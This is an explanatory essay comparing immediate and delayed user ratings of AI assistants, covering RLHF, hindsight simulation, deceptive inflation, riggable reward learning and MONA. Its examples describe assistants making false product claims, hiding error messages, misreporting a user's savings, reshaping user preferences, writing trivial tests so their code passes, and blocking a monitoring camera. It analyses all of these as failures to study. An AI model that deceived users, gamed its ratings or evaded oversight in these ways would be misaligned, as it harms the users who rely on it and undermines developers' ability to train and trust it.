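# Are delayed user ratings harder or easier to game than immediate ones?

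## What immediate and delayed ratings are, and what gaming them means

A user rating is a score that a person gives for an AI system's help, such as a thumbs-up, a number of stars, or a choice between two answers. Companies that run chatbots use ratings to measure how well their products work and to train their systems. Training shifts a system towards whatever earns high scores. Mostly that means better answers, but people also give high scores to flattery, false confidence, and advice that sounds right and turns out badly, so training on their scores strengthens those habits too.

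An *immediate rating* is a user's score for an AI's help at the end of the conversation, before anyone knows its consequences. Most ratings are of this kind. A *delayed rating* is a score for the same help after an interval in which consequences may have appeared, and the *rating window* is the time between the end of the conversation and the rating. Some researchers want developers to wait and train on later ratings, since a user who has followed the advice knows more about it than one who has only read it. The objection is that by then the user remembers the conversation less well, and an assistant still in touch with the user has had more chances to influence the rating. Both points can be true, so the question is which effect is larger, and when.

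### How a rating becomes a training signal

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of it, and train it to imitate good example answers. After that come three steps, which Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, set out. People read two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a second program that assigns each answer a number r, choosing the numbers so that they account for the picks people made. The usual formula is:

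P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answers A and B have equal scores, people are equally likely to pick either. If A scores one point higher, people pick it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

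The formula accounts for raters who sometimes pick the worse answer out of carelessness, but not for raters misled by the answer itself. If raters keep choosing a false claim, the reward model gives false claims high scores, and the language model ends up making more of them.

In the usual version of RLHF, the raters are paid annotators. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons developers want ratings from users instead: they cost nothing, pleasing users is good business, and the feedback lets a company fit the system to each person. Users usually rate one answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down instead of comparing two, so Williams and colleagues used a training method that works from single ratings (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization). They also note that a system normally has no information about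 the annotator who will score it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators on average, whereas users reveal a good deal about themselves when they ask for help. Delayed ratings are mostly proposed for users, because only they live with the advice afterwards.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model with a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. People who tried the update in advance liked it, but it was sycophantic, telling users what pleased them and even validating their doubts and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes in combination, with the thumbs data "likely amplifying" the shift, so the episode does not isolate ratings as the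 cause. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) promised better measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

### A shopper, a television, and what counts as gaming

Liang and colleagues built an artificial shop for their experiments. In one case, a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, which has four times as many pixels as the more common 4K. She can see that the shop has three sets but not their specifications. The shop's chatbot has the specifications, and none of the sets is 8K. It can tell her that, or it can falsely say that two of them are 8K.

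Their score for the outcome is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a set that lacks the feature she required. If she buys one that has it, the score is the price of the cheapest qualifying set divided by the price she paid. For example, if the shop has two 8K sets, at $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scores 0.77. If it has none, the best possible score is 0, and an honest answer gets her that score because she keeps her money and looks elsewhere. This is a simplified, numerical version of *true benefit*, meaning how much the help improved the user's situation by the user's own standards, whatever rating she gave it.

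*Gaming a rating* means raising it without raising the true benefit to the user. The distinction between gaming and improvement comes from work on algorithms that score people, such as credit applicants, who then change their behaviour to score better. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) calls a person's response improvement if it causes a positive change in what the algorithm is trying to predict, and gaming if it changes only the prediction. When people rate an AI assistant, the assistant is the one that adapts, and the user's rating is the prediction. To tell whether a rating was gamed, we can compare the user's rating and benefit with what they would have been if the assistant had told the truth.

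If the assistant learns to ask her what she plans to watch and then finds her a cheaper set that suits her, it has improved, because both the rating and the benefit to her rise. If it tells her that two 4K sets are 8K, it is gaming the rating, which rises while she loses the price of a television. Plenty of behaviour falls between the two. A warm tone, for example, may make advice easier to follow but also make bad advice more convincing. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) treats manipulation and improvement as occurring together in one model, where what counts as manipulation depends on the scoring rule. Gaming likewise depends on the rating used, since a trick that works on an immediate rating may do nothing for a delayed one, and vice versa.

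The definition of gaming does not require intent. The assistant might have misread its own table, and if the mistake raises the rating, training reinforces it just as it would a lie.

Chance error differs from gaming. A shopper may be in a bad mood or hit the wrong star, but these errors have nothing to do with what the assistant told her, and over thousands of shoppers they roughly cancel out. Gaming does not cancel out, because a false claim pushes every rating in the same direction, and more data only strengthen the reward model's tendency to score the claim as good service. Some errors are neither chance nor gaming. A late courier may lower all the ratings the shop collects after delivery, but this happens only where there was a sale, and it affects honest and dishonest sales alike.

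The phrase "by the user's own standards" is hard to apply when those standards change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request of hers for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging does, so it soothes them, and she ends up truly content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start. Whether she has benefited depends on whether we apply her earlier or later standards, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formal rule settles this in general. The television example is easier because the shopper stated her standard before the assistant responded, so we can judge everything the assistant does afterward by that standard, including any attempt to talk her out of it.

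### Where the shop could ask

Suppose the assistant claims that two sets are 8K and she buys one. The shop could ask her for a rating at any of these points. *Outcome evidence* is what she knows, when she gives the rating, about how the advice turned out. *Later contact* is any interaction between her and the assistant inside the rating window.

| When the shop asks | Outcome evidence | Later contact |
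|---|---|---|
| End of the chat | None, only the assistant's word | None |
| That evening, after she has paid | Still none, though her money is now committed | None |
| Day 5, on delivery | The label on the box and the settings menu, if she reads them | Perhaps a delivery message |
| Day 12 | A week of viewing | A chat in which she asks for help with the picture |
| Day 30 | A month of viewing | Several chats, some about this television |

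Only the top row is an immediate rating. It is also the only rating the shop can collect without keeping track of the customer, and the only one she is sure to be around to give.

The middle column is less dependable than it seems, because a good 4K picture looks sharp and someone who never plays 8K material could go the whole month without finding out what she bought. Her true benefit is −1 on the shop's scale whether she finds out or not. If the assistant had told her the truth, she would have had no TV to inspect. In the shop experiments, people who bought nothing likewise learned nothing more before they rated again. So waiting may do a lot to reveal that the false answer was false, but little to show that the honest one was right. That can be enough for training, which depends on which of the two answers scores higher.

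In the chat on day 12, the assistant might tell her that the set's processing gives her "8K quality", which would leave her content. Or it might admit the mistake and help her return the set in time for a refund. She would then really be better off, and her rating on day 30 would partly reflect that help.

Asking at the right moment is also a practical problem. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that collects both kinds of rating. After a chat about shopping, travel or one of seven other topics, a pop-up asks the user for scores on measures such as trust and accuracy. When the user later opens an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the chat, a second prompt shows the original question and answer and asks for a new rating. But the shopper's matching email might well be the order confirmation, which arrives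 before the television does. The researchers acknowledge that an email is only a proxy and does not prove that any consequence has followed.

### The two arguments

Gaming works whenever a false answer gets a higher rating than an honest one would have. Delayed ratings are harder to game if the delay reduces or reverses that advantage, and easier if the delay increases it.

The argument for waiting starts from the premise that the value of advice depends on its results. A shopper who rates the assistant at the end of the chat has to predict those results, almost entirely from what the assistant told her. An assistant whose reward is her rating can therefore get a higher reward by making her prediction too optimistic. Once the television is on her wall, she can see the picture for herself, and nothing the assistant said in the chat can change its resolution. Liang and colleagues make the general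 claim that people are less uncertain about outcomes they have experienced than about future ones, and so are harder to influence. The argument also assumes that she notices the outcome and connects it with what the assistant told her.

The argument against waiting is that the rater's memory and preferences can change in the meantime, partly because of the assistant. On day 30 the shopper only half remembers the conversation she is judging, and may not be sure whether the assistant promised 8K or she assumed it. What she has heard since, some of it from the assistant, can fill the gap. The assistant may also have changed what she wants, so that she now thinks it was silly to insist on 8K. If training credits the day-30 rating to everything the assistant did in the meantime (how far ahead it looks for such rewards is its *training horizon*), then it rewards the later persuasion along with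 the original advice. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the appeal of judging in retrospect, since people's views generally mature, but warn that the idea ignores influence and can give a system "carte blanche" to reshape the person who will do the judging.

The premises are stronger for some kinds of bad rating than for others. Williams and colleagues list four sources of trouble in user feedback: people like validation, they rate before slow harms appear, they cannot see everything the system does, and a few want it to misbehave. Waiting is clearly relevant to slow harms. It often helps with unseen actions too, as when an assistant reports a flight booking that in fact failed and the traveller finds out at the airport. Someone who enjoys being told he is right will probably still be pleased a month later, unless he acted on it and it went badly. A user who wants the system to misbehave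 will lie in a delayed rating just as he would in an immediate one.

### Three things inside one delay

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "delay", which covers time passing, outcome evidence and later contact, though any of these can occur without the others. If the television sits unopened in the hall for three weeks, only time has passed. If the shopper looks up the model number on the manufacturer's site a minute after the chat, she has outcome evidence, but hardly any time has passed. If the assistant messages her ten minutes later to congratulate her on her choice, just before the rating form opens, she has had later contact, but little time has passed and she has gained little outcome evidence.

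Outcome evidence, the passage of time and later contact can affect a delayed rating in different directions. Outcome evidence counts against a false claim whenever the user notices it. The effect of time alone isn't obvious. She may forget the promise, which protects the assistant's rating, but the good feeling from a pleasant chat also fades, and the false claim had raised the rating partly through that feeling. The effect of later contact depends on how the assistant uses it, which depends on what training has rewarded.

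Most studies vary only one of the three. In the shop experiment with human participants, Liang and colleagues collected both ratings in a single sitting of about five minutes and told buyers between the two whether the item met the requirement, so only the outcome evidence changed. Their training method, *hindsight simulation*, works the same way. It shows the rater a simulated outcome before asking for a rating, so no real time need pass and its effects don't come from forgetting. Memory experiments usually lengthen the interval instead, or give people misleading information during it, and they include no purchase to check the memory against.

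Studies of everyday use are more realistic, but several things change between the first rating and the second. Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected follow-up ratings an average of 44 hours after the first ones. In that time, participants had tried the advice, looked things up, and been free to return to the chatbot. They were also shown the original exchange again, so they had less to remember than they would for an ordinary delayed rating. Participants attributed their changed ratings more to outcomes and checking than to the passage of time. But the researchers did not measure how well the advice had worked, and they acknowledge that they cannot distinguish better judgement from hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that one had expected it.

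## The formal argument that waiting helps

Liang and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain why immediate ratings reward false optimism and why showing raters the outcome removes that reward. In a model, unlike in a study of everyday use, researchers can vary the evidence about the outcome while holding everything else constant.

### Foresight and hindsight value

The model divides time into steps. The user talks with the assistant, and once the conversation ends she starts acting in the world. At every step after that she is in some situation s, takes some action a, and receives a reward r(s, a), a number for how well things are going for her by her own preferences. Counting steps from the end of the conversation, her utility is

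U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. U represents true benefit in the model.

The user also has an internal state z, which is mostly what she believes but can include her mood or what she is paying attention to. The assistant's words change z, which affects both what she does (buy the television or not) and what she expects to happen afterwards. The key idea is that training should take account of z only through what she does. If the assistant talks her into a purchase, the purchase should count for or against the assistant, but her hopes for the television should not.

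Write EU(s, z) for the average utility she would get if the world were really in state s and she acted on z. Then there are two ways to score a conversation:

- The *foresight value* averages EU(s, z) over the states she considers possible when the conversation ends.
- The *hindsight value* averages EU(s, z) over the states that a *world model* considers possible. A world model is a program that predicts how things will turn out, in this case a language model.

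The formulas differ only in where the probabilities of s come from. The assistant can change the user's probabilities by talking to her, but it can't change the world model's if the developers leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

Suppose the shopper cares only about 8K, so a set scores 1 on the shop's scale if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. An honest assistant tells her that no set qualifies, she keeps her money, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. A dishonest one tells her that a particular set is 8K. She is 90% convinced and buys it, so the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and making her more certain would push it towards 1. Suppose also that a world model that has never seen the chat puts the chance that a set at this price is 8K at 20%. The hindsight value of her purchase is then 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Persuasion cannot raise the 20% and only makes her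 more likely to buy, which lowers the score.

The world model in this example doesn't have to be perfectly accurate. If it gives 8K a probability of q, a purchase scores 2q − 1, so the false claim scores less than the honest answer whenever q is below one half. But if the world model wrongly puts q at 70%, the false claim scores 0.4 and training reinforces it. Liang and colleagues reply that the assistant has no incentive to manipulate such errors because they don't depend on what it says. That's true, but an assistant could still learn over thousands of conversations to steer shoppers towards whatever the world model overrates. This would be gaming, even if the assistant didn't tamper with anyone's prediction. How much it matters depends on how inaccurate the world model is. In their training runs, even a small, less accurate one left simulated shoppers better off than immediate ratings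 did.

### How much hindsight is enough

Nobody can wait for every consequence of a piece of advice, so it matters how much we lose by stopping early. Lemma 1 of the theory gives a limit on the loss. Take two versions of the assistant, and let D be the true difference between the utilities they produce for users. Let D_N be the difference if we count rewards only up to step N. Then

|D_N − D| ≤ γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

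where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in a single step. The proof is short. D_N leaves out only the steps from N + 1 onwards. In any one of those steps, the two versions' rewards can differ by at most r_max − r_min, which the discount multiplies by γ^(N+1), then γ^(N+2), and so on. Those weights add up to γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ).

With a reward range of 1, the limits are:

| Steps of hindsight (N) | Largest error, γ = 0.9 | Largest error, γ = 0.99 |
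|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 99 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 90 |
| 30 | 0.38 | 73 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 60 |
| Largest possible D, for scale | 10 | 100 |

At γ = 0.9 the error falls quickly. With no hindsight it can be almost as large as the largest difference we could hope to detect, but after 30 steps we can be sure which version is better if they differ by more than 0.38. At γ = 0.99, 30 steps reduce the error very little, and getting it down to 0.05 takes about 756 steps.

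A lot depends on γ and on how long a step is. If a step is a day, γ = 0.9 means the picture on the shopper's television three weeks from now matters about a ninth as much as the picture today. That discount seems far too steep for something she will own for years. With a more realistic γ, a rating on day 30 covers only a small part of her utility.

The limit is a worst case, though, because it allows the rewards after step N to be anything. For a television they are mostly predictable, since a set that lacks 8K on day 5 will lack it on day 500. In Liang and colleagues' first version of the theory, a caption describes the rater waiting until she has experienced the outcome "corresponding to the bulk of reward", which is a better guide to how long to wait than any number of days. A minute in the settings menu may be enough for the television, while advice about a pension could take decades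 to judge.

### From utilities to a rater's choices

Lemma 1 is about utilities, which nobody observes directly. Theorem 1 extends it to a person choosing between two outcomes. It assumes that she is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that she usually picks the better one, makes mistakes more often when the two are close, and has no bias towards either. This is the reward model's formula from RLHF with one extra number, β, for how consistent she is. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards in the two cases and she has seen N steps of each, the probability that she picks the first lies between the two values of

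1 / (1 + e^(−β(R₁ − R₂ ± E_N)))

where E_N is the limit from Lemma 1.

Suppose β is 1 and the first outcome is truly better by 1 point. A rater who could see the whole future would pick it 73% of the time. With γ = 0.9, the theorem guarantees only that a rater with 10 steps of hindsight picks it between 11% and 98% of the time, so she might usually choose the worse one. With 30 steps the range is 65% to 80%, and with 50 it is 72% to 74%. As the number of steps N grows, her choice probabilities approach those of the rater who sees the whole future.

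Liang and colleagues treat ordinary RLHF as the case N = 0, where the range covers nearly everything from 0% to 100%. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, describes how training pipelines rely on preference labels from a single session, so most training is still close to N = 0.

N = 0 is an odd way to represent an immediate rating, because the lemma then drops the rewards the rater hasn't seen, as though she ignored the future. But the shopper who rates at the end of the chat does think about the future, and the assistant inflates her rating by making her forecast too optimistic. Neither the lemma nor the theorem includes an inflated forecast.

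The gap is easy to fill if we assume that after N steps the rater adds her own forecast of all the remaining rewards, and that the assistant fully controls this forecast. Because the rewards are bounded, the forecast and the true value for each version of the assistant both lie in a range of width E_N, so her comparison of the two versions can be off by at most twice E_N. At γ = 0.9, this limit is 18 for N = 0, 0.76 for N = 30 and 0.09 for N = 50. Even an assistant with complete control over the rater's expectations therefore gains almost nothing from it once she has seen most of the outcome. This result is stronger than the original one, and the case for waiting needs it, but it still relies on her judging the first N steps correctly.

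### Does the rater know what happened?

The first version of the theory explicitly assumes that the user can accurately estimate all the rewards she has received so far. The current version makes the same assumption implicitly, by defining hindsight value as the sum of the rewards. Users in this model can therefore be wrong only about future rewards.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who can be wrong about the past. The rater sees only part of what the assistant did and rates it according to her beliefs about the rest. In one example, an assistant has to install two pieces of software on a user's computer. The second installation may fail, and the assistant can hide any error messages so that the user sees a log with no errors. If she thinks it unlikely that the assistant hid a failure, training on her choices teaches the assistant to hide failures.

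Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, where the assistant looks better to the rater by making her overestimate how well things went. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, where the assistant proves its worth with effort it should have spent on the task. They prove that if what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, and training on her choices settles on an assistant that is not truly the best, then that assistant must show at least one of these faults compared with the best one.

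Liang and colleagues treat this as separate from the problem they study, which is misprediction. For delayed ratings the two are connected, because waiting replaces a forecast with an observation, and observations can mislead too. The user with the failed installation will probably find out when she tries to run a program that needs it, so waiting helps her a great deal. It doesn't help the shopper who never plays 8K material. A later rating corrects a false belief only if the user has since seen something that would have looked different had the belief been true.

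The theory in effect assumes that raters have perfect memory. If forgetting only makes a rater less consistent, it matters little. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 in the earlier example lowers the ideal rater's 73% to 62%, but the better outcome still wins over many ratings because chance errors average out. Lang and colleagues point out that people are not Boltzmann-rational in practice, and they treat the assumption as optimistic.

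Errors that consistently favor one conversation are much worse. Suppose the honest conversation was better by 1 point, but the shopper remembers the dishonest one as 1.5 points better than it was. With β = 1, she picks the honest one only 38% of the time, and seeing more steps doesn't help if the bias persists. Theorem 1 shows that seeing more steps reduces the error from not having seen enough, but it doesn't cover bias in how she remembers what she has seen.

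### Can the rater tell a good outcome from a poor one?

Even a rater with perfect sight and memory may not know how good her outcome was. Liang and colleagues give an example in which hindsight failed. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks and wanted the cheapest one. Two of the three models qualified, at $950 and $770. An assistant trained on simulated hindsight told her that the $950 model was the only one with adjustable racks, and she bought it.

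The racks adjust, so everything she sees afterwards agrees with what she heard. Her utility on the shop's scale is 770/950, or 0.81, when it could have been 1, but she has no reason to lower her rating. This was *partial hindsight*, in which the rater learns only about the item she bought. Liang and colleagues also tried *oracle hindsight*, which gives the rater full outcome information and would have let her see the cheaper model. Real customers nearly always have only partial hindsight. The theorem compares two outcomes from the same starting point, but she experiences only one and has to guess the other.

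More ratings will not necessarily solve this. Lang and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of how the rater forms her beliefs, several accounts of what she values may fit her choices equally well. In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the assistant switched off the error messages. Her choices therefore reveal only an average value for the two cases, and an account in which she strongly prefers that error messages be switched off fits the data as well as the true one.

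When the ambiguity does vanish, developers can correct for a rater's mistaken beliefs if they know what those beliefs are. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a rater who overlooks a vulnerability in some code. Developers who know her belief model can still work out what she values from her feedback. Lang and colleagues add that, in these cases, small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the result. But they expect belief models to differ from person to person. For a rating on day 30, the model would have to include what each user has forgotten.

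### Does the assistant stay out of it?

The theory also assumes that the assistant does nothing between the conversation and the rating, and that what the assistant said can affect the outcome the rater sees only through what the user chose to do.

Hindsight simulation satisfies both by construction. The rater gives the rating immediately after the simulated outcome, so the assistant has no interval to use, and the world model is not given the conversation. The rater does see the conversation along with the outcome, so a charming manner can still raise the rating. But the assistant can't change the outcome itself, in which the user learns that the television isn't 8K.

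The model assumes that the user acts alone after the first conversation, which excludes the shopper's chat on day 12, and that her preferences don't change. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for a real rating given a month later.

Lang and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which an AI system manages someone's savings and assures her that they are growing while they shrink. They exclude it from their analysis by assuming that what people observe depends only on the state of the world. The case matters a lot for delayed ratings because the saver could wait a year and still have no evidence of the outcome, only twelve months of reports from the system she is rating. Formally, N is large, but the system made up the rewards she saw.

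The assistant can interfere with outcome evidence even without later contact. During the original chat, it could say that the settings menu always shows 4K because it reports the incoming signal, not the screen's resolution. If the shopper believes this, she will look at the menu on day 5, see 4K, and be satisfied. A simulated outcome is harder to explain away because it shows the rater directly whether the item meets her requirement.

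Real outcomes have the advantage that they can't be wrong. A television's resolution doesn't depend on what anyone predicted, so an assistant rated on real outcomes would gain nothing by exploiting a world model's mistakes. A developer is choosing between a predicted outcome that may be inaccurate but that the assistant can't tamper with, and an accurate one that the rater sees only after a month in which the assistant may be talking to her.

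### What N counts

In the theorem, N is the number of outcome steps the rater has seen, not the length of the rating window. A rater who reads a simulated account of the next year has a large N after two minutes, but N does not grow while the television sits unopened in its box for three weeks.

The interval before the rating doesn't appear in the mathematics. The discount factor γ sets how much a reward matters according to when it arrives, and doesn't affect how well anyone judges it later. Theorem 1 shows that more outcome evidence brings a rater's choices closer to the ideal at a known rate, provided that she reads the outcomes correctly, has no bias, keeps the same preferences, and sees outcomes that the assistant hasn't tampered with. It gives no reason to think that waiting itself improves a rating. If the same evidence were available on day 1 and day 30, the theorem's result would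 be the same for both days, and it doesn't account for any forgetting in between.

In a 2024 workshop abstract, Liang and colleagues credited the improvement to the hindsight gained by "simply delaying human feedback". The version they published in July 2026 instead credits conditioning the feedback on downstream observations, which is what the proof supports. In practice, this means asking for the rating as soon as the user has seen most of what matters. For the television, that is probably day 5, once she has checked the menu, and the theorem gives no reason to wait until day 30.

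## The formal argument that waiting gives the agent more influence

The theorem in favour of hindsight assumes that the assistant has no later contact with the user and that the user's preferences are fixed. Without those assumptions, the assistant can use a month's delay to influence the person who will rate it. Whether it learns to do so in training depends largely on the training horizon.

Researchers disagree about whether a longer horizon gives a system more incentive to influence its users. Some want to keep the horizon short so that the system never learns to invest in changing them. Others have found cases in which a one-step horizon already rewards influence, or in which a longer horizon removes that incentive. Carroll and colleagues tried to reconcile these views. In their definition, an objective rewards influence if every optimal strategy for it makes the user's preferences develop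 differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. Preferences here include beliefs and moods, and the influence may be good or bad. Carroll and colleagues find that the horizon can affect this incentive in three ways.

### What a longer horizon changes

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. Suppose it takes five chats to persuade the shopper that resolution hardly matters. If training credits each chat only with rewards from up to three chats ahead, the first chat gets no credit for a payoff after the fifth, so training never reinforces the plan. Shortening the horizon rules out slow schemes like this one but still allows any scheme that fits within it.

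A longer horizon can also make influence worthwhile despite an initial loss. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories and uses a system that can either show him one or do nothing. Seeing one turns him into a believer. He rates the first at −100, because he is still a sceptic when he sees it, and each later one at +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so influencing Bob is the best strategy only if the horizon is at least three steps.

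Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases where the user has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the original set after the system has changed them. If the long-run average score per step is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then influence is optimal for any sufficiently long horizon, because a one-time loss is eventually outweighed by a gain that recurs. For example, if talking the shopper out of her standards lowers the score by 2 points once and raises the score of every later chat by 0.1, it increases the total score when the horizon covers more than 20 later chats. Real people do change back, which would weaken the result.

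The third effect goes the other way, because a longer horizon can take into account the later harm that influence does. A recommender that shows clickbait gets a high score at once but leaves the user disillusioned. Clickbait is optimal with a horizon of one step, but with a longer one the system does better by showing proper news. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Even with a longer horizon, the optimal strategy returns to clickbait on the last step, because the disillusionment falls outside the horizon.

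A longer horizon can discourage some kinds of influence and encourage others, and the shopper could encounter both in one month. It discourages the false claim about 8K, which, like clickbait, raises the assistant's reward immediately but lowers it once she reads the box. It encourages gradually softening her standards, which resembles the treatment of Bob.

### When the changed user judges the past

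Bob gave each of those scores immediately, as he saw the item. Carroll and colleagues also consider a retrospective objective, which scores everything that happened by the user's final preferences. This is closer to a delayed rating, and it makes manipulating Bob optimal even when training looks only one step ahead. Suppose the system shows him one conspiracy theory. His immediate score is −100, but once he has become a believer, he scores the same item at +100.

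In the clickbait example, the retrospective objective does better than adding up immediate scores. Its optimal strategy is to show news at every step, including the last, because a user shown clickbait would be disillusioned by the time they gave the final score. Late judgement helps here because seeing clickbait turns the user against it, but it fails with Bob because seeing conspiracy theories makes him like them. A delayed rating of the television could help or fail, depending on whether the buyer ends the month annoyed about the resolution or persuaded that she never needed it.

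### Can the agent change the standard?

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a more exact account of what goes wrong when an agent has to learn what its reward is while already acting to maximise it. A *reward function* scores everything that happens. A *reward-learning process* assigns a probability to each possible reward function, based on the complete history of what the agent did and observed.

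Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer. Banking is easier, so success there is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either of them only tells the child something that was already settled. The process is then *uninfluenceable*, which means that the reward function R depends on the environment μ alone:

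P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history), summing over the possible environments μ

The agent's actions affect the right-hand side only through what they reveal about the environment.

But suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". It can now choose its career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a process *riggable* when the agent's strategy changes the reward function it ends up with on average. An agent will even give up reward to rig the process. If asking the mother loses one point whatever the answer, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 point it would get by asking the father. Yet under either career's reward function, asking her scores one point lower than asking him.

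In a simulation on a small grid, where both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither. Without asking, it could count banking as half right, for an expected score of 4.9, though its true score was −0.1. An assistant facing a delayed rating could gain in a similar way by steering the shopper away from doing anything that would settle the question, such as playing an 8K film.

An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent whose side and goal depend on a coin toss. On heads, it plays white and should want white to win. On tails, it plays black and should want black to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal it will receive without changing the side it plays. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the average goal is unchanged, but the agent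 makes the switch because losing is easier than winning. A company that checked only whether its users' average standards had moved could miss this sort of manipulation.

Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise a reward described in an envelope. If someone wrote the description an hour ago, the agent can't change it. If the instruction refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the description itself. A rating on day 30 resembles the second case. An immediate rating is also open to influence, since the assistant has been talking to the shopper throughout the chat. The requirement she stated before the assistant replied, that the set must have 8K, is closest to the first case.

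The user's standard has to stay fixed, though her score may change. If the assistant helps her return the television on day 12, it raises its score by her original standard, as we would want. If it convinces her that 8K is a gimmick, or that she never asked for it, it changes the standard. Evidence about outcomes brings a delayed rating closer to the uninfluenceable case, while later contact with the assistant brings it closer to the riggable one, and a month's wait can include both.

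Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy, in which the agent maximises the reward that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. For ratings, the equivalent is the score the shopper would have given on day 30 without any later contact. Nobody can observe that score for a customer who came back to chat, but a company could switch off later contact for a random group and train on their ratings. Those customers would also lose the help with the refund. Carroll and colleagues make a related objection, that judging by the preferences people would have had without the AI gives up on the AI ever improving anyone's judgement. Armstrong and colleagues are pessimistic about convenient alternatives, and conclude that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

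Longer and more thorough observation of outcomes may not solve the problem, because a powerful enough system can optimise against the observations. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which Paul Christiano posted on the forum LessWrong in 2021, people rely on AI systems whose training rewards outcomes that look good to humans. They build sensor networks and pay for occasional expensive audits, but the systems eventually take over the cameras, so everything people can see still looks fine. The story assumes that alignment is harder than Christiano expected and the outcome worse, but also that society handles AI more competently than he thought likely, so it isn't a forecast. A shopper with a television in her living room is in a much better position than the people in the story. The saver is closer to their position, because her only evidence of how her money is doing comes from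 the system that manages it.

### The date of the rating is not the training horizon

None of this shows that collecting a rating later lengthens the training horizon. The date determines what the user knows and remembers when she judges. The horizon determines which of the assistant's messages training adjusts in response. Developers choose them separately, which gives four combinations:

| | A rating at the end of each chat | One rating on day 30 |
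|---|---|---|
| Training credits a single conversation | Rewards promises that sound good before anyone can check them | Rewards advice that still looks good on day 30, for whatever reason |
| Training credits everything the assistant said that month | Rewards changing her early so that she scores later chats higher | Rewards every message that makes her remember the advice more kindly |

The case against waiting is strongest in the bottom right cell, and much of its strength depends on the horizon. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for an action is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. Suppose the assistant gives its advice, sends ten more messages over the month, and receives one rating right after the last message. At γ = 0.9 per message, the last message gets credit for the full rating, and the original advice gets only about 35% of it. Training would then have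 the most effect on whatever the assistant said just before the rating form opened. Without discounting, all eleven messages get equal credit, so later reassurance still gets as much as the original advice.

If developers credit the rating only to the advice, the agent gets no reward for a reassuring message on day 12. The shopper still rates on day 30, with all the evidence she has gathered about the outcome. Memory experiments show that late suggestions can change what people remember, but this arrangement does not directly train the agent to make them.

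### What short-horizon training gains and gives up

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) presents the best-developed version of confined credit. It combines *myopic optimisation*, which trains each action only on its immediate reward, with *non-myopic approval*, in which an overseer judges how useful the action is likely to be later and adds that judgement to the reward. The agent can still pursue long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer.

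The MONA paper proves how MONA changes an agent's incentives, using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to a reward that counts in its training. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward. Under MONA, the agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action and the reward and approval for that action.

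Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on *multi-step reward hacking*, where several actions together earn a high reward for behaviour the designers don't want. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Training with MONA on the same rewards led to lower scores but better code, as judged by separate, high-quality tests. In another experiment, a simple grid game, an agent had to push a box into a hole in view of a camera. It learned to block the camera and collect the reward twice when trained with a long horizon, but not with a horizon of one step.

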